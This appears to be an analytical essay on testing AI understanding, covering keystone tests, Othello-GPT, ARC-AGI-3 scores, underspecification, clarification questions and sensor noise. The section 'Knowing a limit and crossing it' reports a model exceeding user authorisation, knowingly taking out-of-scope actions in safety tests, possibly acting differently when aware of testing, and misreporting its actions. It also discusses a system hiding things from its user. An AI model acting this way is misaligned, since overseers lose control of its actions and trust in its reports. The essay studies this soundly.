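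Teachers can keep exams short because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Somebody who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Mancoridis and colleagues formalize this by letting f* be the correct interpretation of a concept and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any f in F_h that gives correct answers to all of them equals f*.

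Answering the keystone questions correctly is enough to show that a person understands the concept. The same questions are a valid test of language models only if the set of interpretations that models can have, F_l, is the same as the set that people can have, F_h. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but still misapplies the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the villages that were supposedly only painted fronts.

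Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether it rhymed, answered that it didn't.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. After a correct definition, their failure rate was 0.40 when they had to produce an example, 0.40 when they had to edit one, and 0.55 when they had to say whether something was an example. Guessing gets half of the questions in that last task right, so the 0.55 is the error rate doubled to make 1 equal to chance. The models got a little over a quarter of those questions wrong.

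A second procedure needs no human graders. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes related questions, answers them, and then judges its own answers in a separate query. It also writes some deliberately wrong answers, so that approving everything earns no credit. The average rate was 0.62, which means the model's judgement contradicted whether it had meant the answer to be correct about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, since a model can also approve its own mistakes. But that assumes every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and some could come from ambiguous questions or arithmetic errors.

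They also asked each model to produce an example of a concept and later to classify that example. The resulting incoherence scores rank the models very differently from the second procedure. GPT-4o had one of the highest incoherence scores, 0.64, but one of the lower rates on the second procedure, 0.46. Gemini 2.0 scored 0.09 for incoherence and 0.86 on the second procedure. If both measured how well a model understands concepts in general, one would expect them to agree more.

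One objection is that a single definition is too easy a test, even for people. Many students can recite the quadratic formula but can't use it. The researchers therefore added correctly classified examples to the keystone, but this improved performance on later questions only modestly. Their standard was demanding, though, because a model had to answer ten more questions. A system that gets one question in twenty wrong will answer ten in a row correctly only about 60 per cent of the time.

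Another objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. Each example is persuasive, but giving the same test to a group of people would have answered the objection better.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The reasoning about keystones doesn't depend on the rates. An exam written for people is informative because of the ways people make mistakes, and nobody has shown that machines make mistakes in the same ways. But an AI model that misapplies a concept may still have an internal model of it. Under the formal definition, a single wrong answer makes f differ from f*, whereas the working definition of understanding allows degrees.

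### Looking inside Othello-GPT

Behavioural tests do not show what produces the behaviour, so some researchers look directly for an internal model. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its training data were lists of moves and did not include the board or the rules.

To find out whether such a network represents the board, researchers train a *probe*, a small program that uses the network's internal activity to predict what is on each square. A successful probe shows that the activity contains this information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, dust on a robot's wheels might reveal which corridors it has visited without affecting where it goes next.

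Li and colleagues therefore altered the network's activity so that the probe detected a different board position. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal in that position, which is good evidence that it used its record of the board.

Later work complicated the result. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues got different probe results depending on whether they described the board in the standard way or inverted it according to whose turn it was. A probe for the wrong description could therefore miss a representation that exists. If probes can recover several descriptions, they can't show on their own which one the network relies on. jylin04 and colleagues also found that a network trained on Othello used "bags of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb, rather than a coherent model.

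These findings can all be true. Many small rules might each update part of a record of the board, and the network might then use that record to choose moves. Whether this counts as understanding the game depends on what else the network can do with the record.

### What a network carries over to a new task

Vafa and colleagues test this by training a network a little further on a related task and seeing how it generalises from a few examples. In their main case, they examine whether a network that predicts orbits can get from Johannes Kepler's kind of knowledge to Isaac Newton's. Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits. Newton later explained those orbits with laws that also applied to many other problems.

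They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it to give the gravitational force on each planet, which under Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1 per cent of the points. The network's answers for the other points were poor.

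They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and searched for a formula that described the network's answers. Each of five samples gave a different formula, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The network probably doesn't contain these formulas, because a program that searches for a short formula will return an odd one whenever the answers follow no simple rule. But answers based on Newton's law should have produced the same formula every time.

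The network may not have had enough information to succeed. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a light planet follows the same path whatever its mass, so nobody can work out its mass from its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this. For our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses no longer mattered. In the larger experiment, they supplied two correct answers for every test system, after which only the distance varied. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the results were still poor.

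A simple comparison program did recover Newton's law from the same number of examples, which shows that the task is possible. But that program received the true masses, positions and velocities, while the network had to infer them.

The experiment is good evidence that a network can predict almost perfectly without gaining knowledge that transfers to a closely related task. It is weaker evidence that the network had no model at all, because it may have learned something like Kepler's geometry, which is also a model and is enough to predict orbits.

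Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models, o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a list of a planet's positions and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other positions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data. The models may have learned the law but failed to identify that it applied, and a robot in an unfamiliar situation could fail in the same way.

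The results for Othello are more mixed than the researchers' summary suggests. The researchers gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on 100 examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different sequences of moves leading to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a network of the type used in Othello-GPT scored 0.70 with earlier training on the game and 0.71 without it. The network with earlier training was also more likely to confuse different boards, especially when they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained networks to draw the board, the drawings often contained mistakes but still implied the correct legal moves.

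Yet the earlier training helped with other questions about the board. The trained network could tell whether black or white had more pieces 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the untrained one, so it had learned something about the pieces that it could reuse. It had probably learned the parts of the board that matter for legal moves better than the rest. Similarly, a hospital robot trained only to reach its destination might learn which doors open but very little about the people behind them.

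This method requires permission to retrain the system, which most companies don't give outsiders. Retraining may also fail to draw on knowledge that the system has.

### Unfamiliar environments

Evaluators can also put a system into a small world it has never seen and test what it learns there. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure for this called WorldTest. The system first explores an environment without a goal or reward, and can restart it at will. It then receives a task, often in an altered version of the environment. Evaluators tell it the type of task in advance but not the details, so it can't practise the answer.

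The AutumnBench benchmark applies the procedure to 43 grid worlds, some of which imitate things like plant growth. Each world has three tasks: choosing which of six pictures fits a hidden part of the final scene, noticing when a rule changes, and bringing part of the grid into a given arrangement. These tasks test whether the system can predict, detect surprises and act, which is close to what coping requires.

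Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five language models from 2025, and people did better on all three types of task. During exploration, about an eighth of people's distinct actions were restarts and another eighth were pauses, while the two combined made up less than 7 per cent of each model's actions. People tended to repeat similar actions after restarting, as one would to test a guess. The models sometimes detected that the test contradicted a rule they had learned, but still applied the rule.

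The comparison favors people, however, because the "human" score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts by different people, whereas each model had one attempt. If only five of the 20 people chose the right picture, the human score was still perfect. Twenty people guessing at random among six pictures would get a perfect score on almost a quarter of the problems. The differences in how people and models explored don't depend on this scoring method, and are probably the more reliable result.

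ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the aim as well as how to win. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 environments. The score for each level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that takes 20 actions where that person took 10 earns 25 per cent. This penalises trial and error, which matters for the hypothesis because trial and error is the main rival to having a model.

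Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard test set-up, or "harness", and 99.9 per cent with another harness on the same day. With the second harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

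### Whose score is it?

The two harnesses differ in what Astra can retain. The standard one carries forward only the notes Astra writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they remain usable. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at a reasoning effort of "none", far more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort.

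OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The same settings raised Sol's overall score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Many people then compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7.

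One reason to count only the standard score is that it compares all models under the same conditions. Another is that extra software can contain its author's understanding. The Decoder reports that, with a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, so the knowledge of the first game was evidently in the harness.

That objection doesn't apply to Astra's memory, which contains no information about the games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction. The Decoder quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepting general settings that every customer can use. Erasing most of a person's thoughts after each move would be an odd way to judge whether she understands a game.

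So Astra scored 99.9 per cent together with its memory, and that combination is a good candidate for understanding, because the hypothesis is about systems and a hospital would buy the whole system. But the lower score shows that the system's performance depends heavily on that memory.

A bigger doubt is whether the games are still unfamiliar. Developers of recent models have known the format since March and could have trained on similar games without seeing the test items. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2 per cent in July. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and did worse on one game that combined rules in an unusual way. It is unclear whether Astra's gain has a similar explanation.

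Astra's notes offer some evidence beyond the score. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact notation of its own, along with plans several steps long. When it could also write and run programs, it built simulations of a game and checked their predictions against what happened in play. This looks very much like building a model of the game and using it. An evaluator could test this further by changing a rule in the notes and seeing whether Astra plays differently.

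ARC Prize says the result is not proof of artificial general intelligence, and that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. The games also don't include false sensor readings or a queue of urgent calls. Astra's performance is strong evidence that a machine can quickly learn how a small, predictable environment works, but it doesn't show how well the machine would cope with vague goals, noise or overload.

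### Is varied performance the only evidence there is?

Some might object that this scrutiny holds machines to an unfair standard. A teacher concludes that a student understands if the student can answer questions, cope when the numbers change, explain the answers and solve an unfamiliar problem. She never looks inside the student's brain. On this view, sufficiently varied performance is the only evidence of understanding we have for anyone, so a machine that provides it should also be said to understand. Bieger and Thórisson consider understanding an internal property, but they too compare testing for it with testing any human or animal ability, and think that more tests of more kinds give a more reliable answer.

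The reply is largely right about what should persuade us. Wide enough variation rules out stored answers, for the same reason that nobody could build the complete table for the delivery robot. It is less effective at ruling out a large collection of rules of thumb, which takes up much less space than a table. The Othello networks chose legal moves more than 99 per cent of the time, and their gaps showed up only under a different type of question. The variation has to break the connections that a shortcut would depend on, and a thousand similar questions may not do so.

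The comparison with people also leaves out that a teacher has a good idea of which mistakes to look for, because she has met many students and is a person herself. Evaluators have much less experience of how machines go wrong, and that experience is soon outdated because the machines keep changing.

Evaluators with full access to a machine can get evidence beyond its performance. They can alter what a robot has stored, as in the corridor test, which a teacher can't do with a student. But most outside evaluators don't have such access to the leading commercial models and have to rely on what the models do.

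## Underspecified requirements

The nurse's order and the robot's training can both be underspecified, but they need different remedies. The robot can ask the nurse what she meant by "quickly", but it can't get clarification from the old delivery records it was trained on.

### When the training data leave the answer open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different networks that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these networks over another, so the one it produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights.

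Underspecification produces networks that perform alike on ordinary tests but fail differently elsewhere. Misleading training data, by contrast, can give every network the same fault. One program for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. Any network with the best possible score on those images would have to use the ink, so training a new one would reproduce the fault.

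D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 50 copies would typically beat the worst by about 11 points. The copies' scores on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of which would do better on pixelated ones.

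Most of the decline was common to all 50 copies, though, since the average fell by 56 points. When the researchers changed the brightness of the photographs, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. So underspecification explains why the copies differed on pixelated images, but not why they all did badly.

The differences can still matter a lot to a buyer. In another test, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The networks' accuracy varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new one. A clinic with the new camera could not have used the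 standard test to choose between them.

These results fit Richens and Everitt's conclusion that records alone generally don't determine what causes what. If a shortcut and an accurate model of the hospital fit the delivery records equally well, training may produce either. But the stress tests measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the copies that coped better with pixelation had better internal models or just shortcuts that happened to be less affected by it.

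Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found evidence of a similar problem in language models when they compared successive versions of the same models on requirements that the prompt didn't mention. After one update, GPT-4o was 48 per cent less likely to write text that a reader could skim. An update changes much more than a random seed does, so this isn't the same experiment. But a developer who relied on the old behaviour would be in much the same position as the clinic, because the prompt didn't specify it.

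### Guessing, asking and keeping options open

When the request itself is incomplete, the robot has three sensible options. It can infer what the nurse meant from the circumstances, ask her, or take the action that is easiest to undo. In the last case, it might set off for the pump at once but keep the blood samples from its previous errand on board, so that it can still deliver them if the request turns out not to be very urgent.

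Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading of the order, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of a question. If the robot acts on the likeliest reading, its average loss is

(1 − p) × L.

If the robot asks and the answer settles the matter, it loses c. Suppose one reading has probability p = 0.7, a wrong guess loses L = 10 and a question loses c = 1. Acting on that reading loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, so the robot should ask. If a wrong guess loses only 2, acting loses 0.6 on average, so the robot should act. The two options are equally good when p = 1 − c/L. With c = 1, the robot should therefore ask unless it is at least 90 per cent sure when L = 10, or at least 50 per cent sure when L = 2.

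Taking a reversible action lowers L. If keeping the samples on board reduces the loss for a wrong guess from 10 to 2, the robot no longer needs to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for assistants that answer ambiguous questions. When users could easily correct an answer, asking first was often no better than answering and accepting a correction. Acting first works only if somebody notices the mistake in time to fix it.

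Answers can also be unhelpful. Suppose a wrong guess loses 5, acting without asking loses 1.5 on average, and asking a question that settles the matter loses 1. If the nurse is busy and her reply settles it only half the time, asking loses 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 on average, so the robot should act without asking.

Finally, a question has no value if every possible answer leads to the same action. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory that blends sweets. The planner has outdated prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting the glucose price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the planner gains nothing by asking about that price. Correcting the maltose price changes the best blend. A planner that asked about whatever affected profits would waste a question on glucose.

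### Where the numbers come from

The nurse's order contains none of the numbers in the robot's calculation. The 70 per cent depends on what nurses on Ward 6 usually mean by "quickly" and on what has just happened there. How bad a wrong guess would be depends on what could happen if a robot squeezes past a patient on crutches, and how much a question would inconvenience the nurse depends on whether she has her hands free.

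A rule that the robot asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold can't replace these estimates, because the right choice also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot is 70 per cent confident in two cases, one where a mistake carries a penalty of 10 and one where the penalty is 2. It should ask only in the first, but a threshold of 80 per cent would make it ask in both, and a threshold of 60 per cent would make it act in both.

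Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make the same complaint about existing systems. Their alternative weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands from the user. They tested it on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and report that it always matched or beat the best hand-tuned methods. This implies that a simple rule can sometimes do as well if it is well tuned, but somebody has to tune it for each task, which requires knowing how harmful mistakes are and how much questions burden the user.

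People seem to consider both the likelihood and the size of a possible loss when deciding whether to ask for clarification. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) conclude from two experiments that people tend to ask in proportion to the risk of a substantial loss.

The robot has to get this information from somewhere, but not necessarily by working it out from a model. Training on many past orders might give it a habit of reading "quickly" correctly and of asking in roughly the right situations. Its behaviour would then reflect the numbers without the robot representing them separately.

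### How far learned defaults go

Yang and colleagues measured how often language models meet unstated requirements. They chose three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as reminding travellers about visas. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the 20, and checked whether three models' outputs met the stated and unstated requirements.

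Leaving a requirement out reduced the models' accuracy on it by 22.6 per cent on average. Yet in 41.1 per cent of cases the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. They also met most of the requirements that developers had written into real prompts when those requirements were left out. However, GPT-4o had suggested many of the candidate requirements, which may have favoured things that language models tend to do anyway.

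The models guessed best when the right answer varied little from case to case. They met 70.7 per cent of unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9 per cent of those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning about the weather. When a requirement was unstated, accuracy also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another, and large drops after an update were almost twice as common.

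Stating every requirement in the prompt can make a model less likely to meet each one. The models met a requirement 98.7 per cent of the time when it was the only one in the prompt, but with 19 requirements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 85.0 per cent and the smaller Llama 3.3's to 79.7 per cent. Yang and colleagues got better results from a program that tested which requirements had to be stated for a given model and left out the rest.

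So defaults can replace much of the understanding a system would otherwise need when the missing detail is conventional. The hypothesis would predict the weak results on conditional requirements, because meeting them depends on recognising the situation. But these results don't prove that a model lacks knowledge, since it may know that July is the rainy season somewhere and still not guess that the developer wants a warning.

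A default also averages over many users. If the nurses on Ward 6 add "quickly" to every request, a robot that learned the word in other hospitals will rush too often there. To correct this, it has to learn something about Ward 6, which it could do by adjusting a single number for each ward. That number would be a very simple internal model, like the running sum in the heating controller.

### Coding agents that could have asked

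Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, studied what happens when a software agent can ask for clarification. They had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified without the important details. Six models then worked under three conditions: with the full description, with only the shortened one, and with the shortened one plus a simulated user who knew the missing details. In the third condition, the instructions told the agents that details were missing and required them to ask.

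Every model solved more problems when it could ask questions, with gains of up to 74 per cent over the shortened description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the performance it had with the full description, while DeepSeek-v2 reached 59 per cent and Llama 3.1 reached 54 per cent. The agents had been told to ask, so these figures measure how well they used the answers, not whether they would have noticed that information was missing.

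A separate experiment tested whether agents recognise missing information. Each agent received either a full or a shortened description, with instructions that either allowed or encouraged questions. An agent that recognises missing information should ask often about the shortened descriptions and rarely about the full ones.

| Model | Full, neutral instructions | Shortened, neutral instructions | Full, strong encouragement | Shortened, strong encouragement |
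|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 56% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 19% | 36% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 3% | 6% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 30% | 69% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 43% | 93% | 94% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages show how often each agent asked a question. Strong encouragement roughly doubled how often Llama asked, but it still asked about complete descriptions as often as incomplete ones. Qwen never asked. All three Claude models got better at telling the two apart, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 also began to ask about more than a third of the complete descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but even it could have spotted the shortened descriptions by their obviously brief and vague style, without working out what a repair would require.

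The Claude Sonnet models read the code first and asked only about things they couldn't find there. Qwen asked straight away, including about details it could have found in the code. It needed about six questions per problem to get roughly as much information as Claude Sonnet 4 got from four. Learning how the program works before deciding what to ask looks much more like using a model of the environment than asking out of habit does.

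OpenAI's audit of this benchmark found that some models had seen the problems before. This makes the results harder to interpret, because an agent that remembers the official fix doesn't need to infer the missing details or ask for them. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe Qwen filling a gap correctly from its knowledge of published standards for two-digit years. They attribute this to strong prior knowledge, but also mention leaked data as a possible reason for high scores when details are missing.

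### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often supply the missing details later in a conversation, whether or not anybody asks. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) simulated this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one example, a boy wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. Eight snowballs melt each hour, which leaves a gain of 12, so he needs five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until the boy is ready, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours.

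The experiment covered 600 instructions, six kinds of task, 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. On average, performance was 39 per cent lower when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. Models kept 95.1 per cent of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the splitting itself didn't cause the drop. Reliability changed most. A model's good and bad attempts at the same split instruction differed by about 50 points out of 100.

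Laban and Hayashi found that the models made assumptions about missing details, offered complete answers too early and then relied on those answers. Repeating the facts helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the instructions were split across messages, 76.6 when a final message restated everything, and 90.9 when it received the same pieces at the start. It had all the information by the end of the conversation, so its earlier answers probably lowered its score.

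*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that models do worse on multi-turn maths problems when their past responses stay in the conversation, and describes invented details that carried over from one turn to the next. In effect, the model has a poor record of which facts came from the user and which were its own guesses. An engineer could help the system cope by deleting the guesses from the conversation, even though this would not improve its knowledge of the user.

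The problem persists in newer experiments. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) had users add to their requests, revise them or switch to a different task. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30 per cent compared with a single complete request, and on programming tasks several agents, including GPT-5.1, used up their allowance of 100 tool calls. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) split 750 questions into parts and put them to systems that look up documents before answering. Some systems failed to find the right evidence, and others found it but didn't combine it into a correct answer.

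### Choosing the right question

Tang and colleagues test whether an agent can work out which missing facts matter. Their benchmark has 43 planning tasks, in areas such as routing and staffing. A simulated operator, modelled on real conversations, knows several facts that are missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. These deadlines sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. A solver calculates the effect of each fact exactly, so nobody has to judge whether the agent asked a good question.

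Tang and colleagues gave the tasks to four language models. When the models had all the facts, 5 to 28 per cent of their initial plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58 to 98 per cent when they had to ask for them. By asking, the models discovered 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the similar but irrelevant ones.

The operator answers only questions about particular things, so "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply. A real dispatcher would probably be more helpful, and this rule must account for some of the bad plans. But the rule applies equally to facts that matter and facts that don't, so it can't explain why the agents barely distinguished between them. The same models planned well when given complete information, so they could evidently represent the problem, but they made little use of that ability when choosing what to ask.

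Real people were also less forthcoming than simulated users. After an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent of replies from an ordinary simulated user. The earlier experiments with coding agents and split instructions used simulated users, so they may overstate how easily an agent can recover by asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a system that calculates the value of a question before asking it. A language model lists several things the user might want and gives each a weight. For a possible question, the system simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold that the user can set.

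On household tasks, this system satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent, although it asked about five times as many questions. Always asking was also about six points worse than the explicit method. The users were simulated and the explicit method does much more computation before each decision, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from modelling the user. It does show that a system can learn to ask many questions without learning which ones are useful.

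Other methods train models to ask better questions. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), an automated judge checks a model's questions against a list of the details missing from each request, and conversations that cover most of the list become training examples. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a language model to score the questions, and reports more successful tasks with shorter conversations. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how different kinds of missing information affect success in programming and bases the training on the results.

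Such training could improve a model's knowledge of its environment, or it could teach a habit such as always asking for the error message. The habit would be useful, but the knowledge behind it would be the researchers', as with the robot's charging rule. Researchers could use Tang and colleagues' paired facts to tell which the model had learned, because a system with only the habit would keep asking for a usual detail even in tasks where it made no difference.

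### Knowing a limit and crossing it

A request usually leaves open how far the system may go to fulfil it. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), which relies partly on a Wall Street Journal report, describes this tendency and reports that in some tests the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, and that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the problem.

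A failure like this could come from poor understanding or from the wrong motivation, and the behaviour would be the same. Suppose a user is 70 per cent likely to approve of an extra step. An unwelcome step would do the user 10 units of harm and a question would do 1, so the system should ask, but it goes ahead. It may have misunderstood the situation, either by putting the chance of approval at 95 per cent, which would cut the expected harm from 3 to 0.5, or by putting the harm of an unwelcome step at only 2. Or it may have estimated both numbers correctly and still gone ahead, because its training rewarded finished tasks so strongly that the 10 units of harm count for only 2 in its decisions.

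An investigator can try to separate failures of understanding from other failures by changing one thing at a time. If the system stays within its limits after a clearer explanation, it probably misunderstood them before. If it can already say which actions are out of bounds and takes them anyway, a clearer explanation is unlikely to help. But stating the limits correctly may not show that the system understands them, since Mancoridis and colleagues found that language models often state a rule correctly and fail to apply it.

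Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra provide some evidence of the second kind. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated security tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway, for instance on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In some tests, the instructions ruled out anything not listed, so ignorance of the rule is an unlikely explanation there.

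The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behavior. If the model believed that nothing real was at stake, it correctly understood that part of its environment but still failed to follow its instructions.

Cases like this support Steunebrink's point that understanding alone isn't enough. A system that didn't share its user's priorities could use an accurate model of her to predict what she would object to and hide it from her. Improving the model would then make the system harder to supervise. An engineer who can't tell whether a robot misread its orders or ignored them can at least lock the doors it mustn't go through, which works either way.

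## Noisy and misleading input

Even when the nurse's order is clear and the robot follows it, the delivery can fail because some of the robot's input is false or irrelevant. How the robot should handle this noise depends on which kind it is.

*Random error* varies from one reading to the next without a pattern. If the robot's scanner measures the distance to a wall with a typical error of 1 metre, the average of 100 independent readings has a typical error of 1/√100 = 0.1 metres.

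*Systematic corruption* shifts every reading in the same direction. If a smear on the scanner makes all distances come out half a metre short, their average will also be half a metre short, however many readings the robot takes. To correct the error, the robot or an engineer needs a second source of information, such as a wall at a known distance.

*Irrelevant material* can be accurate. While asking for a pump on Ward 6, the nurse might mention that two pumps on Ward 8 are broken. Averaging or checking against a second sensor won't filter out this remark, because it is true, so the robot needs some way to tell what its task depends on.

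### Separating signal from noise

Each reading combines a true value with an error, and the reading alone doesn't determine how large each part is. Suppose four readings put an obstacle in a corridor at 10, 12, 9 and 11 metres. The obstacle could be a parked trolley measured by an imprecise scanner, or a porter pacing up and down, measured by a precise one. Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption about obstacles or scanners, such as that most obstacles in the corridor stand still.

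This does not necessarily support the hypothesis, because the assumption can be very slight, and the engineer can make it rather than the program. A moving average replaces each reading with the mean of the last few, which works well only if the true value hardly changes in that time. The engineer who chose the method presumably knew this, while the program only adds and divides.

A Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects since the 1960s, makes much more use of a model. It predicts the next position from a model of motion, takes a sensor reading, and combines the two according to their variances. (The variance is the square of the typical error.) If P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sensor, the weight on the sensor is

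K = P/(P + R),

and the new estimate is the prediction plus K times the difference between the reading and the prediction.

If the model predicts position 10 with variance 4, and the sensor reads 15 with variance 1, then K = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 and the estimate is 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14. If the sensor's variance is 16 instead, K falls to 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and the estimate is 11. The variance of the estimate is (1 − K) times the prediction's variance P, which gives 0.8 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. In both cases, this is lower than the variance of either the prediction or the sensor.

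The robot now drives at 1 metre per second with the worse sensor, taking one reading a second. If each second of driving adds 0.8 to the variance, the next prediction again has variance 4, so K stays at 0.2. A moving average of five readings has a variance of 16/5 = 3.2, the same as the filter's. But its readings are two seconds old on average, so it places the robot 2 metres behind its real position. The filter doesn't lag, because it moves its estimate forward by a metre each second.

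The moving average does better when the filter's model is wrong. Suppose the wheels spin on a wet floor, so the robot stays where it is while the filter keeps adding a metre a second. The estimate runs ahead until each correction cancels the false metre. The error e then satisfies e = 0.8(e + 1), so e = 4, and the filter places the robot 4 metres too far along the corridor for as long as the wheels spin. The moving average loses its lag within five seconds. With the better sensor, the variance of the prediction would settle at about 1.4 and K at about 0.58, so the filter would be only about 0.7 metres out. A wrong model therefore does the most harm when the sensor is poor, which is also when a correct model helps most.

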